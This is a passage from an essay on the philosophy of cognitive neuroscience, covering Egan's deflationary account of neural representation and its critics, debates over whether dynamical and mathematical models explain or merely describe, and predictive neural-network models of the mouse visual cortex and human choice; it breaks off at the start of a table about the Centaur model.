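Researchers usually begin with a capacity they already describe in terms of content, such as seeing the edge of a table. A gloss connects the mathematics to that capacity. It also lets them count the filter's outputs as successes when edges caused them and as mistakes when something else did. Early in an investigation, when there is hardly any theory to gloss, talk of content can serve as a placeholder for a structure nobody has yet described.

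Noam Chomsky had gone further, arguing that talk of what a visual state represents belongs only to the informal presentation of Marr's theory. He kept the word "representation" for the states themselves. Egan objects that far too many inner states would then count as representations, and that scientists need some notion of content to connect their theories with the capacities they want to explain.

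The researcher's purpose also helps determine which content to assign. A certain state usually occurs in a frog's brain just before it shoots out its tongue. In a pond, that state correlates with flies, with frog food and with small dark moving things. Egan suggests that a theorist might choose *fly* to explain the frog's place in its environment, *food* to explain how it survives, and *small dark moving thing* to explain how the mechanism works.

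### The argument for a gloss

We can set out Egan's argument in four premises:

1. Researchers can fully explain a cognitive capacity by specifying the function a system computes, the structures and processes that compute it, and the relevant facts about its normal environment.
2. Content about the world would belong to the theory only if the theory classified states by their content, and natural facts alone determined what that content was.
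3. Computational theories classify states by the function they help to compute, which can stay the same when the content changes.
4. Natural facts leave several contents open, and theorists choose among them to suit their purposes.

Egan concludes that content about the world is not part of the theory.

The second premise may set too high a standard. Doctors choose the threshold for high blood pressure partly for convenience, but high blood pressure still helps to explain strokes. Egan could reply that the pressure itself explains the strokes and the threshold only helps us to talk about the pressure. Most of her critics accept her standard, or don't dispute it, and attack the other premises.

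Orlandi (2026), reviewing Frances Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation*, objects to the claim that purposes determine content. Orlandi argues that we may be unable to say exactly what an animal's neurons represent, but it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on us. Some attributions are better than others because of how the mechanism works and what surrounds it.

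Egan agrees with the last point. She says nobody could justify interpreting a system's states as representing stock prices unless those states tracked the market. So both sides accept that natural facts rule out most contents, and they disagree about the few that are left. Suppose an experimenter dangles a black bead in front of the frog. The frog's state is mistaken if it represents food, but accurate if it represents a small dark moving thing. The frog's nerves and tongue do the same in either case, so we can't tell which description is right by watching them. A realist needs some other fact to decide between them, such as why frogs came to have this state.

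Orlandi also thinks Egan begs the question when she says that the same kind of state could have had a different content. An ear that computed the same function as Marr's filter would have states of the same kind as those in the eye only if a state's content doesn't affect its kind, and that is part of what the two sides dispute.

### Face cells that compute the same function

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2025), Johan Heemskerk accepts Egan's standard and argues that one study meets it. Le Chang and Doris Tsao (2017) recorded from face-responsive cells in macaques. They reduced each face to 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture and hue. Each cell also has 50 numbers, which describe how strongly it responds to each of these features. Its firing rate depends on the dot product of its numbers and the face's, found by multiplying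 the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

If only two numbers describe a face, it might have a shape of 3 and an appearance of 2. A cell with weights (1, 0) responds with 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3, so its response depends only on shape. A cell with weights (0, 1) responds with 2, so its response depends only on appearance. Both cells compute a dot product, but Chang and Tsao classify one by the shape it encodes and the other by the appearance. Heemskerk concludes that they classify the cells by content rather than by the function the cells compute.

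Egan could answer that "take the dot product with (1, 0)" and "take the dot product with (0, 1)" are different functions. Heemskerk replies, correctly, that we learn very little about face recognition from the numbers (1, 0) until we know that the first number stands for shape. But Egan could put that information in the ecological component, as a correlation between the cell's firing and the shapes of faces.

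Heemskerk thinks correlations are too plentiful for this. People with faces usually have hands too, but hands play no part in recognising faces. To narrow the choice, Heemskerk asks what the brain can decode. Suppose a cell fires at 50 Hz for green and 100 Hz for blue, but the cells that receive its signals treat any rate above 50 Hz as 50 Hz. An experimenter can tell the two colours apart from the cell's firing, but the rest of the brain can't. A feature that later cells can't recover makes no difference to what the animal does, so we shouldn't include it in the content.

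Heemskerk draws three principles from the case. Content is more likely to be part of a theory, and not a gloss, when:

1. the researchers have a hypothesis about what the brain itself can decode;
2. they describe the content in technical terms that experiments can test, such as 25 measured dimensions of shape;
3. the capacity they are explaining involves dealing with things in the outside world, as recognising faces does.

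By the second principle, even Chang and Tsao's description of cells as representing *faces* is a gloss, because they never give "face" a technical definition.

The case weakens Egan's claim that a theorist's explanatory purposes have to settle content, since what later cells can decode doesn't depend on those purposes. But the evidence is incomplete. Chang and Tsao used about 200 cells to reconstruct with high accuracy the faces that the monkeys saw. This shows what researchers can decode, and Heemskerk agrees that the claim about the monkey's own brain needs further tests. Even if it passes, Egan could accept every causal fact that Heemskerk cites and still deny that these facts amount to content.

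### Which function does a system compute?

Egan's argument also requires there to be a fact about which mathematical function a system computes. Facchin argues in *Troubles with mathematical contents* that natural facts don't determine this either. Suppose a device adds any two numbers from 1 to 9. If each number stands for the US president at that position in the sequence, the device takes Jackson, the seventh, and Harrison, the ninth, and produces Lincoln, the sixteenth. The contents can be unclear even when the function is clear. A gate that turns high voltages into low ones, and low into high, computes "not" whether a high voltage means true or false.

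*On Egan's Conception of Computation*, by Shagrir, reports that Egan answers Facchin by dismissing deviant interpretations because they explain nothing. In her view, mathematical content is there to characterise the causal organisation that gives a system its capacity, and an interpretation that assigns presidents doesn't help with that. According to Orlandi, Egan also compares mathematical content to measurement in her book. We may assign an object's mass the number 7 on a scale of grams, but the object has no meaningful relation to that number, and on a scale of kilograms we would assign it 0.007.

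If interpreting a system is like measuring a mass, two equally good interpretations are no more of a problem than two units for the same mass. But Orlandi wonders whether mathematical content should then count as content. Egan says there is little point in asking whether neural structures really represent particular vectors. This makes Facchin's objection less serious, because Egan needs only a good description of the causes, but it also leaves very little that is semantic in the theory proper.

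Shagrir gives a harder example, in which both readings of a gate like Dewhurst's explain something. The gate's output is high when at least one of its inputs is high, and the inputs come from sensors on the left and right of an artificial arm's grasping surface. If pressure makes a sensor's signal high, the gate's output is high whenever there is pressure on either side, and we explain the arm's movements by saying that the gate computes OR. If pressure instead makes the signal low, the output is low only when there is pressure on both sides, and we explain the movements by saying that the same gate computes AND.

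Shagrir concludes, as Sprevak did, that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. If that is right and content about the world is only a gloss, then the computation is also partly a gloss, which Egan denies. Shagrir writes that Egan has yet to give her view of such cases.

One possible answer is that the wiring of the sensors determines which function the gate computes. Whether pressure raises or lowers a signal is a causal fact that we can discover without asking what the signal represents, so Egan could appeal to it without bringing in content. But then the same gate would compute different functions when connected to different sensors. That would make it harder for her to claim, as her argument requires, that Marr's filter computes the same function in any environment.

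### Finding the vehicles

Egan's realism about vehicles assumes that researchers can identify the relevant neural states without relying on a gloss. Mace and Roskies dispute this in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*. They reply that neuroscientists look for activity that correlates with something they have chosen to study, such as the appearance of a cue, and provisionally say that the activity represents it. As neuroscientists learn more, they may revise the content, the function and the vehicle together. For instance, they may decide that the vehicle is the timing of a cell's spikes rather than their number, or a whole population rather than one cell.

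Egan had already answered a similar argument from Bechtel about place cells in the rat's hippocampus. She agrees that talk of representation guides the search for mechanisms. But she thinks the achievement is finding out what makes a cell fire and how its firing affects behaviour, and that once researchers know this, saying the cell represents a place adds nothing of theoretical significance.

Egan's answer is convincing about how researchers discover things, since what helps them find something need not explain it. Mace and Roskies could still ask what makes one way of grouping neural activity the right one. Experiments can help, because downstream cells may respond to the timing of spikes but not their number. But brain activity has many effects, and to decide which ones matter we have to say which capacity we are explaining. When a reader of her summary raised this point, Egan accepted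 that we describe the capacity in terms of content from the start, but denied that the explanation must therefore mention content too. Mace and Roskies suspect that her position is unstable, and that she will have to become either a pragmatist about vehicles or a realist about content.

Michael Kirchhoff objects to realism about vehicles for a different reason. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, he points out that the mathematical description of Marr's filter leaves out randomness and allows infinite precision, which no real cells have, though he accepts that the description may be approximately true. Egan had already compared such cases with pocket calculators, which also compute addition only under idealisation. Her comparison suggests that a state can be real even if the account of what it does is idealised.

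### Explaining success and failure

Egan's most important premise is that the theory proper is enough to explain a capacity. Facchin argues against it by pointing to errors that artificial networks make when classifying images. Researchers know the mathematics of these networks, but they were surprised to find that changing an image too slightly for people to notice can make a network misclassify it with high confidence. Other networks often misclassify the same altered image in the same way. The numbers inside the networks differ, so those numbers don't explain why the networks make the same error.

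According to Facchin, the proposed explanations rely on content. For example, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) attribute the errors to features that help a network classify images but that a tiny alteration can disturb. Egan could treat these features as facts about the images, and so as part of the ecological component. Facchin doubts that the environment can explain the errors, because they carry over even between networks trained on different images. This isn't decisive, because different sets of photographs can share many regularities. The example shows that we can't explain the shared errors from the numbers inside one network, but it doesn't show that we have to mention content.

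Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), argues that content explains why behaviour succeeds or fails. He starts with outcomes that a system reliably produces in a range of conditions and that evolution, learning or the organism's own survival has helped to stabilise. The system's inner states have relations to the world, such as correlations, that it can exploit to achieve these outcomes. The relations that explain how the system achieves them determine what the states represent.

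We can compare this with Egan's account by returning to the cup. Suppose your hand is out of sight at (2, 1), so you know where it is only by feel. You are wearing glasses that make everything look one unit further to the right. The cup is at (5, 5) but appears to be at (6, 5). Your brain correctly subtracts (2, 1) from (6, 5) and gets (4, 4), and your hand lands one unit to the right of the cup.

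A miscalculation can't explain this failure, because your brain didn't make one. Shea can say that your brain misrepresented the cup's position. Egan can say that a state that normally occurs when a cup is at (6, 5) occurred when the cup was at (5, 5). The two explanations predict the same miss, and both involve a relation between the brain and the cup. Shea thinks this relation helps determine content, while Egan puts it in the ecological component.

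Shea and Egan's disagreement is easier to see when a brain state has several relations to the world that could be used to assign its content. Orlandi reports that Shea takes a toad's brain to represent nutritious flying objects, while the philosopher Karen Neander takes it to represent moving, wormlike stimuli. A wormlike strip of cardboard can trigger a toad's snapping but doesn't feed it, so we have to mention food to explain why snapping usually keeps toads alive. This is a good reason to prefer Shea's content if we want to explain survival. Egan would answer that someone who wants to explain how the toad's eye selects its targets has an equally good reason to prefer Neander's.

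Matthen thinks that a perceiver's responses can help determine content. A lighting effect can produce the same pattern in the visual system as a sphere. People who reach for it will cup their hands, and if they see it on a slope they will expect it to roll. They have learned that spheres roll, and they can recognise spheres by touch, so the natural explanation is that they took it for a sphere. Egan could describe how the visual pattern causes each response, but she would then need a separate account for people who recognise spheres by touch, which is the difficulty that Keller's case raised for Stich. On her present view, she can use one generalisation for both groups if she counts it as part of the gloss.

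### Using the world as a model of the brain

Richmond also keeps representational notions, but as a way of using the environment to model the causes inside the brain.

For example, a mouse walks three metres east and four metres north, and then runs straight home. Home is five metres away, three metres west and four metres south. This geometrical fact also describes what the mouse's brain does, because the brain takes in distances and directions and produces the right path. When neuroscientists say that the brain represents the distances and directions, they are using the geometry to describe the brain's causal structure. They can also use the geometry to work out what to look for, such as activity that keeps a running total of the distance travelled in each direction.

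Richmond finds the same practice in research on the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for working out the positions of the sun and moon. Researchers can describe its pin and slot as reproducing an irregularity in the moon's motion without deciding whether the device really represents the moon.

On this account, to say that the brain represents one thing rather than another is to propose a model that experiments can support or undermine. For example, it once seemed that cells in the rat's brain might represent the direction in which the animal intended to turn, but rats tend to move to one side before they turn, so the cells' activity could also follow from the animal's location. Richmond thinks this is enough to justify modelling the cells by location. The choice of model depends on what scientists want to explain, but also on which model is accurate.

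Calling something a misrepresentation is then a way to simplify a model. Mineralogists set aside crystals that don't fit the ideal form as imperfect, and neuroscientists can often set aside cases where tiredness makes someone mistake a lamp for a face. If a kind of error reveals something about the causes, as when people regularly see faces in electrical outlets, neuroscientists can include it in the model.

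Richmond is sympathetic to Egan, but notes that critics accuse her of either getting rid of representations or redefining them. He avoids both charges by not giving a definition. But this means he doesn't distinguish brains from other systems that we could model in the same way. He accepts that someone could describe even Watt's governor in representational terms, though this would rarely be useful.

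Shea might ask why the environment should be such a good model of the brain. Part of Richmond's answer is that evolution can give a brain a structure that matches that of its surroundings, and Shea could cite the same match to explain why behaviour succeeds. But Richmond denies that a history of selection is necessary for a good model or guarantees one. Scientists disagree about how to model the motor cortex, which helps to control movement. Some model its cells as tuned to features of the body and its surroundings, while others model the activity of the whole population as moving through a state space under its own dynamics. Richmond thinks they should choose the models that are more accurate, predict more and explain the movements better, and that a definition of representation wouldn't help them choose.

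## Whether a mathematical model explains or only describes

Richmond would have scientists choose the models that explain movements better, but it is not obvious what a model has to do to explain. An equation can fit and predict a phenomenon without explaining it. For example, the line of debris from the last tide is a good guide to how high the next one will come, but it doesn't explain why the water rises. Gervais (2015), in *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, discusses the worry that some dynamical models also predict without explaining, which philosophers call the "mere description" worry.

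The question comes from an older debate. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that we explain an event by deriving it from a law and earlier conditions. Dynamical explanations often seem to have this form, since modellers derive a system's later states from its present state and an equation. But we can also derive the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, even though the shadow doesn't explain the height. *In Defense of Dynamical Explanation* (Nolen, 2013) recounts a second reason for separating prediction from explanation. Adding a pendulum's colour to a model that predicts its period leaves the predictions as good as before but makes the explanation worse, because the colour makes no difference to the period.

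A model stated in semantic terms can also describe without explaining. For example, a psychologist might draw a box labelled "encodes the face", with an arrow to another labelled "compares it with memory". The diagram may fit what people do, but it doesn't specify what in the brain does the encoding or comparing. Chirimuuta (2013), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that words such as "encode" and "represent" can be "filler terms", which make an explanation look complete when it is not.

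### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, propose a test for telling explanations from redescriptions. They think a model in cognitive or systems neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if it meets two conditions:

1. Its variables correspond to the parts of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon, or to the activities, properties or organisation of those parts.
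2. The dependencies between its variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations between the parts, which may be measurable.

They call this the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. Neither condition concerns what a variable is about, so a model can meet both without semantic terms.

Craver's account of how a nerve cell releases its chemical signal is a good example of the kind of explanation mechanists want. An impulse reaches the end of the cell and opens channels that let in calcium. The calcium sets off a chain of reactions among proteins, which frees a small sac of the chemical and brings it to the cell's outer membrane. The proteins then open a pore, and the chemical escapes. The account names a part at each step and describes what it does, so we can work out what would happen if a drug blocked the calcium channels.

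The two brightness circuits that responded alike to every pattern of light show why such a requirement is attractive. If the real cells excite one another, then w in the equation with feedback corresponds to the strength of their connections. Nothing in the other equation corresponds to that strength, so only the equation with feedback meets the requirement.

It is less clear how much of a model has to correspond to parts or causal relations. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, reports that Kaplan elsewhere requires only that at least one variable correspond to an identifiable part, and at least one dependency to a causal relation. But Kaplan also thinks that a model which meets this requirement explains better the more relevant detail it includes. He allows modellers to leave out details that they don't know or that their computers can't handle.

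Mechanists who accept this claim about detail rate the Hodgkin-Huxley model, one of the most successful in neuroscience, poorly as an explanation. Its equations predict the course of a nerve impulse from changes in how easily sodium and potassium pass through the cell's membrane. They leave out the channels that produce these changes, and how those channels work was unknown until the 1970s. Craver therefore considers the original model a "mechanism sketch" at best. The philosopher Arnon Levy and others answer that its lack of detail is a strength, because the same equations apply to neurons in different species with quite different channels. They hold that the model still describes causes, but abstractly. One can therefore reject the claim about detail and keep the mapping requirement.

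Artificial neural networks are also a problem for the claim about detail. The people who build a network know every connection in it, but, as Chirimuuta points out in a discussion of models of the visual cortex, they often don't understand how it arrives at its classifications. Kaplan could reply that most of those details are irrelevant to any particular classification. But then modellers need a way to decide which details are relevant, and adding more detail doesn't provide one.

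### What the finger equation leaves out

Kaplan and Craver judge that the equation for finger coordination fails their test. The test requires the equation's variable to correspond to a feature of whatever produces the behaviour, but relative phase is a feature of the behaviour itself. The numbers a and b don't correspond to any known muscle, nerve or brain area either. The equation compactly describes when one pattern of movement changes to the other, without identifying what in the nervous system causes the change.

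Supporters of dynamical models point out that the same equation fits other cases. In 1990 Richard Schmidt, Claudia Carello and Michael Turvey found a similar switch between two people who each swung a leg while watching the other's. Supporters think that unifying such different things counts in a model's favour. But a blindfold would end the coordination between two people and hardly affect one person's fingers, and nobody could learn this from the equation because it has the same form in both cases. Kaplan and Craver consider similar patterns in other systems "merely suggestive", since each of these also needs an explanation. Gervais agrees that unification is valuable but not enough, because a description of one system doesn't become an explanation of it by fitting others.

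A better defence is that the equation predicts what would happen in conditions nobody has tried. The philosopher James Woodward, whose account Kaplan and Craver rely on, holds that we explain something by citing factors that would change it if they changed. An experimenter can set the pace with a metronome or nudge a finger, and the equation predicts the result. According to Gervais, mechanists reply that we must also show why these predictions follow.

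This answer may be too strict. Craver's account of the nerve cell doesn't explain why calcium binds to proteins, and every explanation has to stop somewhere. It seems fairer to say that the equation explains why the fingers don't switch back at the pace where they switched before, given how they influence each other, but not why they influence each other in that way. Even Nolen, who defends dynamical explanation, treats the finger equation as a model that may be accurate and well supported without being explanatory.

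### One equation for many kinds of neuron

Researchers sometimes want to explain why different systems behave alike. Ross gives an example that starts with a 1948 experiment, in which Alan Hodgkin injected currents of various strengths into single nerve cells from crabs. Some cells, which he called class I, fired slowly when the current was weak, and their firing rate rose smoothly as he increased it. Class II cells needed a stronger current to start firing, began at a higher rate, and changed little as the current increased further. Researchers have since found class I firing in crustacean motor neurons, the rat hippocampus and most neurons of the mammalian cortex.

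These cells differ greatly in their parts. There are over 100 types of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically uses its own mixture of more than a dozen channel types. It is therefore puzzling that so many of these cells fire in the same way.

Mathematicians answer this by simplifying detailed models of the cells in two steps. They first sort the variables by what they do and how fast they change. The processes that drive an impulse upward are usually much faster than those that bring the voltage back down, so modellers can replace a fast variable with the value it quickly approaches. This leaves two variables, one for the voltage and one for recovery. In all the class I models, the switch from rest to repeated firing then involves the same change in state space, called a saddle-node on invariant circle bifurcation. For the second step, Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved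 in 1986 that a continuous change of variables turns every model in a large family with this bifurcation into the same "canonical" equation:

dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ + (1 + cos θ)I

The angle θ is the cell's position in its firing cycle, and one trip around the circle is one impulse. The input I is measured from the level at which repeated firing begins.

With I = −1/3, the right side is zero at −60 and +60 degrees. The cell rests at −60. It returns there after a small push, but a push past +60 sends it all the way round, through an impulse at 180 degrees and back to rest. As the input I grows, the two points move toward each other. They meet at 0 degrees when I reaches zero and then disappear, so the cell has no resting point and fires repeatedly.

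Just after the resting state and the threshold merge and disappear, the cell still moves very slowly through the place where they met, which is why class I cells can fire so slowly. With an input of I = 0.01, the cell's speed is 0.02 at 0 degrees and 2 at 180 degrees. A full cycle takes π/√I units of time, which is about 31 units at I = 0.01 and 16 at I = 0.04. Near the onset of firing, four times the input therefore gives twice the firing rate, whatever channels the cell has.

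Ross grants that someone who had only the canonical equation might merely be describing the cells. The explanation comes from the reduction, which shows that the differences between the cells don't affect this feature of their firing. Modellers therefore remove the detail on purpose. A model with all the channels of a crab neuron could explain why that neuron fires as it does, but it would not apply to a rat neuron. Ross borrows the philosopher Robert Batterman's distinction between asking why one system behaves in a certain way and asking why many different systems do. Answering the second question requires showing which differences between the systems can be ignored.

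The canonical equation fails the mapping requirement, because θ stands for the activity of the whole cell and I comes from outside it. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, calls this a "global" model, one that relates a system's inputs to its outputs by a single principle. Mechanists usually dismiss such models as black boxes.

A mechanist can reply that the theorem assumes the bifurcation. It shows that all models with this bifurcation behave alike near the start of firing, but not why crab and rat neurons both have it. Explaining that requires studying the currents in each kind of cell. The reduction also starts from detailed models, and we trust it partly because their variables correspond to parts of neurons.

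This reply is right about where the evidence comes from, but it weakens the requirement. It implies that an explanatory model need not itself map onto a mechanism, as long as we know how it relates to models that do. Ross can accept this, because she thinks explanatory models must bear some relation to real neurons and denies only that the relation has to be a direct mapping.

### Why so many circuits divide

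Chirimuuta has another counterexample, in which a model explains a response by what it is good for. Some V1 cells respond strongly to a vertical bar. If an experimenter lays a horizontal bar across it, they respond much less. This is hard to explain if each cell simply adds up signals from the eye. In 1992 David Heeger proposed that the cortex also divides each cell's response by the activity of the cells around it:

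normalised response of cell i = Eᵢ/(σ² + ΣE)

Here Eᵢ is the cell's response before the division, and ΣE is the total for the local population, including the cell itself. The constant σ² determines how strong the contrast must be before the response levels off.

If σ² is 10 and the vertical bar alone gives one cell a value of 30 and its neighbours zero, that cell's normalised response is 30/(10 + 30), or 0.75. Adding a horizontal bar that gives a neighbouring cell a value of 40 reduces the first cell's response to 30/(10 + 30 + 40), or 0.375. The response halves even though the cell receives the same signal from the eye.

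Heeger and Matteo Carandini later suggested a mechanism in which neighbouring cells inhibit one another. But when experimenters blocked inhibition by the chemical GABA, the horizontal bar still reduced the response, which this mechanism did not predict. Researchers have found the same division in the retina, the auditory cortex, areas that help to control eye movements and the smell circuits of invertebrates. These circuits appear to carry it out in several ways. In 2012 Carandini and Heeger concluded that the circuits share a computation but probably not a mechanism. They called it a "canonical neural computation", one of a small set of operations that brains use repeatedly.

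Division can help a brain by preserving differences between cells' responses. Suppose a line gives two cells the values 60 and 30, and raising the contrast multiplies both by ten. If neither cell could go above 100, both would reach that limit and their responses would be identical. With division, the responses go from 0.6 and 0.3 to about 0.66 and 0.33, so the first is still twice the second. Division can also reduce repetition. Neighbouring parts of a natural scene tend to be alike, so the cells that respond to them tend to carry the same information. Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli showed in simulations that normalisation makes the responses of such cells more independent, which lets a population carry more information.

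Chirimuuta argues that explanations of this kind meet a standard that mechanists accept, because they let us work out what would have happened if things had been different. Her clearest example is the Gabor function, a wave that fades out with distance from its centre. It describes how some V1 cells respond to light in different parts of the scene. None of its parameters refers to a cell or a connection, so it fails the mapping requirement completely. But this shape gives the best possible combination of precision about where a striped pattern is and how fine its stripes are. If the animal needed to know only where things were, we would expect its cells to respond differently.

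The usefulness of a response explains why cells have it only if some process, such as evolution or learning, tends to produce useful responses. Chirimuuta cites work by Martin Wainwright and colleagues, who found that the way early visual cells reduce repetition depends on the statistics of natural images and can change quickly. This is better evidence than a match between the cells and an ideal design, because it connects a change in the images to a change in the responses.

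In *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation*, Kaplan rejects the conclusion that canonical computations call for a distinct kind of explanation. A mechanist can point out that each circuit has a mechanism, even if the mechanisms all differ. Heeger's equation correctly predicts the effect of the second bar, but it gave no reason to expect the effect to survive a GABA blocker. Chirimuuta doesn't deny this. She compares her explanations to those that cite what Mayr called ultimate causes, and thinks neuroscientists also need mechanistic explanations.

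Chirimuuta's examples also come closer to semantic description than the canonical neuron does. Although one can calculate how much information a cell carries without saying what its firing is about, it is natural to say that the cell's responses are good for telling where a pattern is, and this mentions something in the world. Egan would put the relation between the cells and the pattern in the ecological component of the theory and treat the rest as a gloss. So Chirimuuta's argument shows that a model can explain without corresponding to parts of a mechanism, but it leaves open whether such explanations need content.

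### Four demands on an explanation

Nolen argues that dynamical models can meet every demand that mechanists place on their own models. Nolen's example is a model of epilepsy by Theoden Netoff and colleagues (2004). In the hippocampus, cells in region CA3 tend to fire in bursts, while those in CA1 tend to produce longer seizures. Netoff and colleagues suspected that wiring caused the difference. CA3 has more long-distance connections, which quickly carry activity back to cells that have already fired. In CA1 activity spreads more slowly, so it keeps reaching cells that are ready to fire.

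They simulated networks in which most connections were local and a few were long. Three numbers described each network: how many neurons it had, what share of the other neurons each one connected to, and what share of the connections were long. They could make a network behave normally, seize or burst by changing only its connections. They got the same result with three different models of a single neuron, and then reduced the network to a model with one or two variables.

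Nolen checks this model against four demands:

1. An explanatory model should have evidence in its favour. With connections like those of CA1 the model seizes, and with connections like those of CA3 it bursts, as recordings from the two regions show.
2. It should be accurate about what it describes. The model gets the pattern of connections right, and the details it omits make no difference to the result.
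3. It should support counterfactuals. The model predicts how a network would behave with more or fewer long connections, including networks unlike either region.
4. It should help people control the system. The model identifies the wiring and the strength of the connections as things to change.

A model can meet the first two demands without being explanatory, as Nolen acknowledges. A curve drawn through recordings of past bursts could meet both, but it couldn't predict what happens when the wiring changes, which the network model was built to do. The evidence that the model meets the fourth demand is weaker, because Netoff and colleagues changed the connections in a simulation, which doesn't show whether the same change would stop a seizure in living tissue.

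Mechanists have three replies. The first is that the model explains only because it maps onto a mechanism. Nolen answers that the model's three numbers are statistics, not parts, and that many different patterns of wiring have the same statistics. This isn't convincing, because the mapping requirement explicitly allows variables to correspond to the organisation of a mechanism, and the share of long connections is a feature of its organisation. Nolen takes the requirement to mean that every relevant part must have its own counterpart in the model. The epilepsy model fails that test, but so does almost any usable model. If the requirement is read more leniently, as Kaplan reads it, the epilepsy model meets it and is no longer a counterexample.

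They can also say that the model is only a sketch, which researchers will complete when they know more about the neurons. Nolen has a good answer to this objection. The model contains no placeholders, and it gave the same result with three kinds of model neuron, so there is little reason to think that a more realistic neuron would improve the explanation of why the two regions differ.

Finally, mechanists can argue that if the parts explain the dynamics, the dynamics add nothing to the explanation. Nolen replies that when one thing explains a second and the second explains a third, the first need not be a good explanation of the third. For example, the way cells grow in a young brain may explain why CA3 has so many long connections. But someone who asks why CA3 bursts wants to know about the connections, and learning how cells grow would not help much. The mechanists' argument would also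 count against mechanisms, because more basic regularities explain why mechanisms exist.

### Models that are both dynamical and mechanistic

Mechanists don't object to differential equations, and many dynamical models meet their requirement. In the equations for Beer's simulated agents, each variable is the state of one model neuron and each coefficient is the strength of a connection, so the equations correspond exactly to the mechanism inside the agent. Zednik uses one of these agents to argue against the common view that all dynamical explanations follow Hempel's pattern.

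His other example is an error infants make when reaching for a hidden toy. An experimenter repeatedly hides the toy in one place, and the infant reaches for it there. When the experimenter then hides it in a second place while the infant watches, the infant often reaches for the first place again. Esther Thelen and colleagues explained this error in 2001 with an equation for how a plan to move develops. The plan depends on what the infant sees and on the memory of earlier reaches. According to Gervais, the model refers to processes at several levels, including memory and the planning of movement in the brain. The finger equation refers only to the movements it describes.

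Gervais concludes that some dynamical models are mechanistic and others are not, depending on how we interpret their variables. Modellers can "upgrade" a purely predictive equation by working out which parts and activities its variables stand for. On this view, the upgraded equation describes a mechanism and still yields predictions in the way Hempel described.

He thinks the other dynamical models still have some value as explanations. He agrees with the mechanists that prediction, support for counterfactuals and unification are not enough, but argues that some of these models also provide understanding. He relies on an account by Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, in which scientists understand a theory when they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. The canonical neuron fits this account well. Once we know that the cell slows down near the place where its resting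 point disappeared, we can see without solving the equation that it will fire slowly at first.

But people can understand a false theory just as well in this sense. Astronomers who thought the sun went around the earth could also see roughly what followed from their theory. Gervais admits that a critic may deny that understanding is enough for explanation, but claims that models which provide understanding are at least more than mere descriptions.

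Barack (2021) observes that cognitive neuroscientists describe both the dynamics and the mechanisms of the brain when they explain cognition. Even the finger equation may be part of a mechanistic explanation. In 1998 Viktor Jirsa, Armin Fuchs and Scott Kelso published a model that connected finger coordination with activity in the cortex, though mechanists and dynamicists disagree about whether such work supports the mechanists. If researchers found that b measured the strength of particular connections between the two halves of the brain, the equation would meet Kaplan's lenient version of the requirement without any mathematical change.

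## Prediction with models that have no semantic interpretation

The finger equation has few enough terms that researchers can look for what each one corresponds to in the brain. Many recent models of brains and behaviour, however, are artificial neural networks with hundreds of thousands to billions of adjustable numbers fitted to data. Usually nobody knows what a given number corresponds to in the brain or what the network's internal states are about. Such networks mostly fail the mapping requirement, so they are a good test of how well models can predict without a known mechanism or meaning.

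### Forecasting the mouse visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching natural videos. The network has four modules. One uses the mouse's eye position to compute its view of the screen, and another processes its running and pupil size. The third, a large core, converts this information into features of the scene. The fourth, the readout, predicts each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of 512 features at one place in the scene. The researchers did not specify what any of these features should be.

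They then tested whether the core would work for other animals. They froze it and fitted only the other three modules to each of four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of video. For comparison, they trained the whole network from scratch on each new mouse's data alone.

Neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same video, so no model can predict a recording exactly. Wang and colleagues estimate the correlation that a perfect model could achieve and divide the tested model's correlation by it. If the limit for a neuron is 0.5 and a model's predictions correlate with the recording at 0.4, the model scores 0.8. On new natural videos, the models with the shared core passed a median score of 0.65 in all four mice with less than 30 minutes of data from each. The models trained from scratch needed more than an hour.

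A harder test used five kinds of stimuli that were absent from the training data: still photographs, drifting stripes, flashing dots, moving noise and clouds of moving dots. With 16 minutes of natural video from a new mouse, the models with the shared core scored above 0.55 on the stripes. The models trained from scratch again needed over an hour of video to do as well. Wang and colleagues also used the shared core to estimate each neuron's preferred orientation. For the 11% of neurons that were most selective in the model, the estimate typically differed by 4 degrees from the orientation measured in the living mouse.

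These scores are medians, so half of the neurons scored lower. Accuracy also depends on which neurons researchers count. For instance, *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, which describes simpler two-layer networks for mouse and monkey V1, analyses only the 14,504 of 29,608 recorded mouse neurons that responded reliably. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only parts of the visual system in mice passively watching a screen.

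One result suggests that the network learned something about the cortex's anatomy as well as its responses. The 512 weights for each neuron predicted which of four visual areas it was in with 68% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. They also predicted which of 11 anatomical types it belonged to with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% for guessing. The training data included no anatomy, but the weights summarise what each neuron responds to, and neurons in different places and of different types respond to different things. The result therefore doesn't mean that the network is wired like a cortex.

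### Centaur

Centaur is a language model trained to predict human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected 160 psychological experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, choices and results. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices. This added only 0.15% to the number of parameters.

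Binz and colleagues score a model by the probability it gives to the choice each person made. They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities. The table shows these averages for four tests, converted back into typical probabilities. The tests gave people different numbers of options, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Cognitive model |
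|---|---|---|---|
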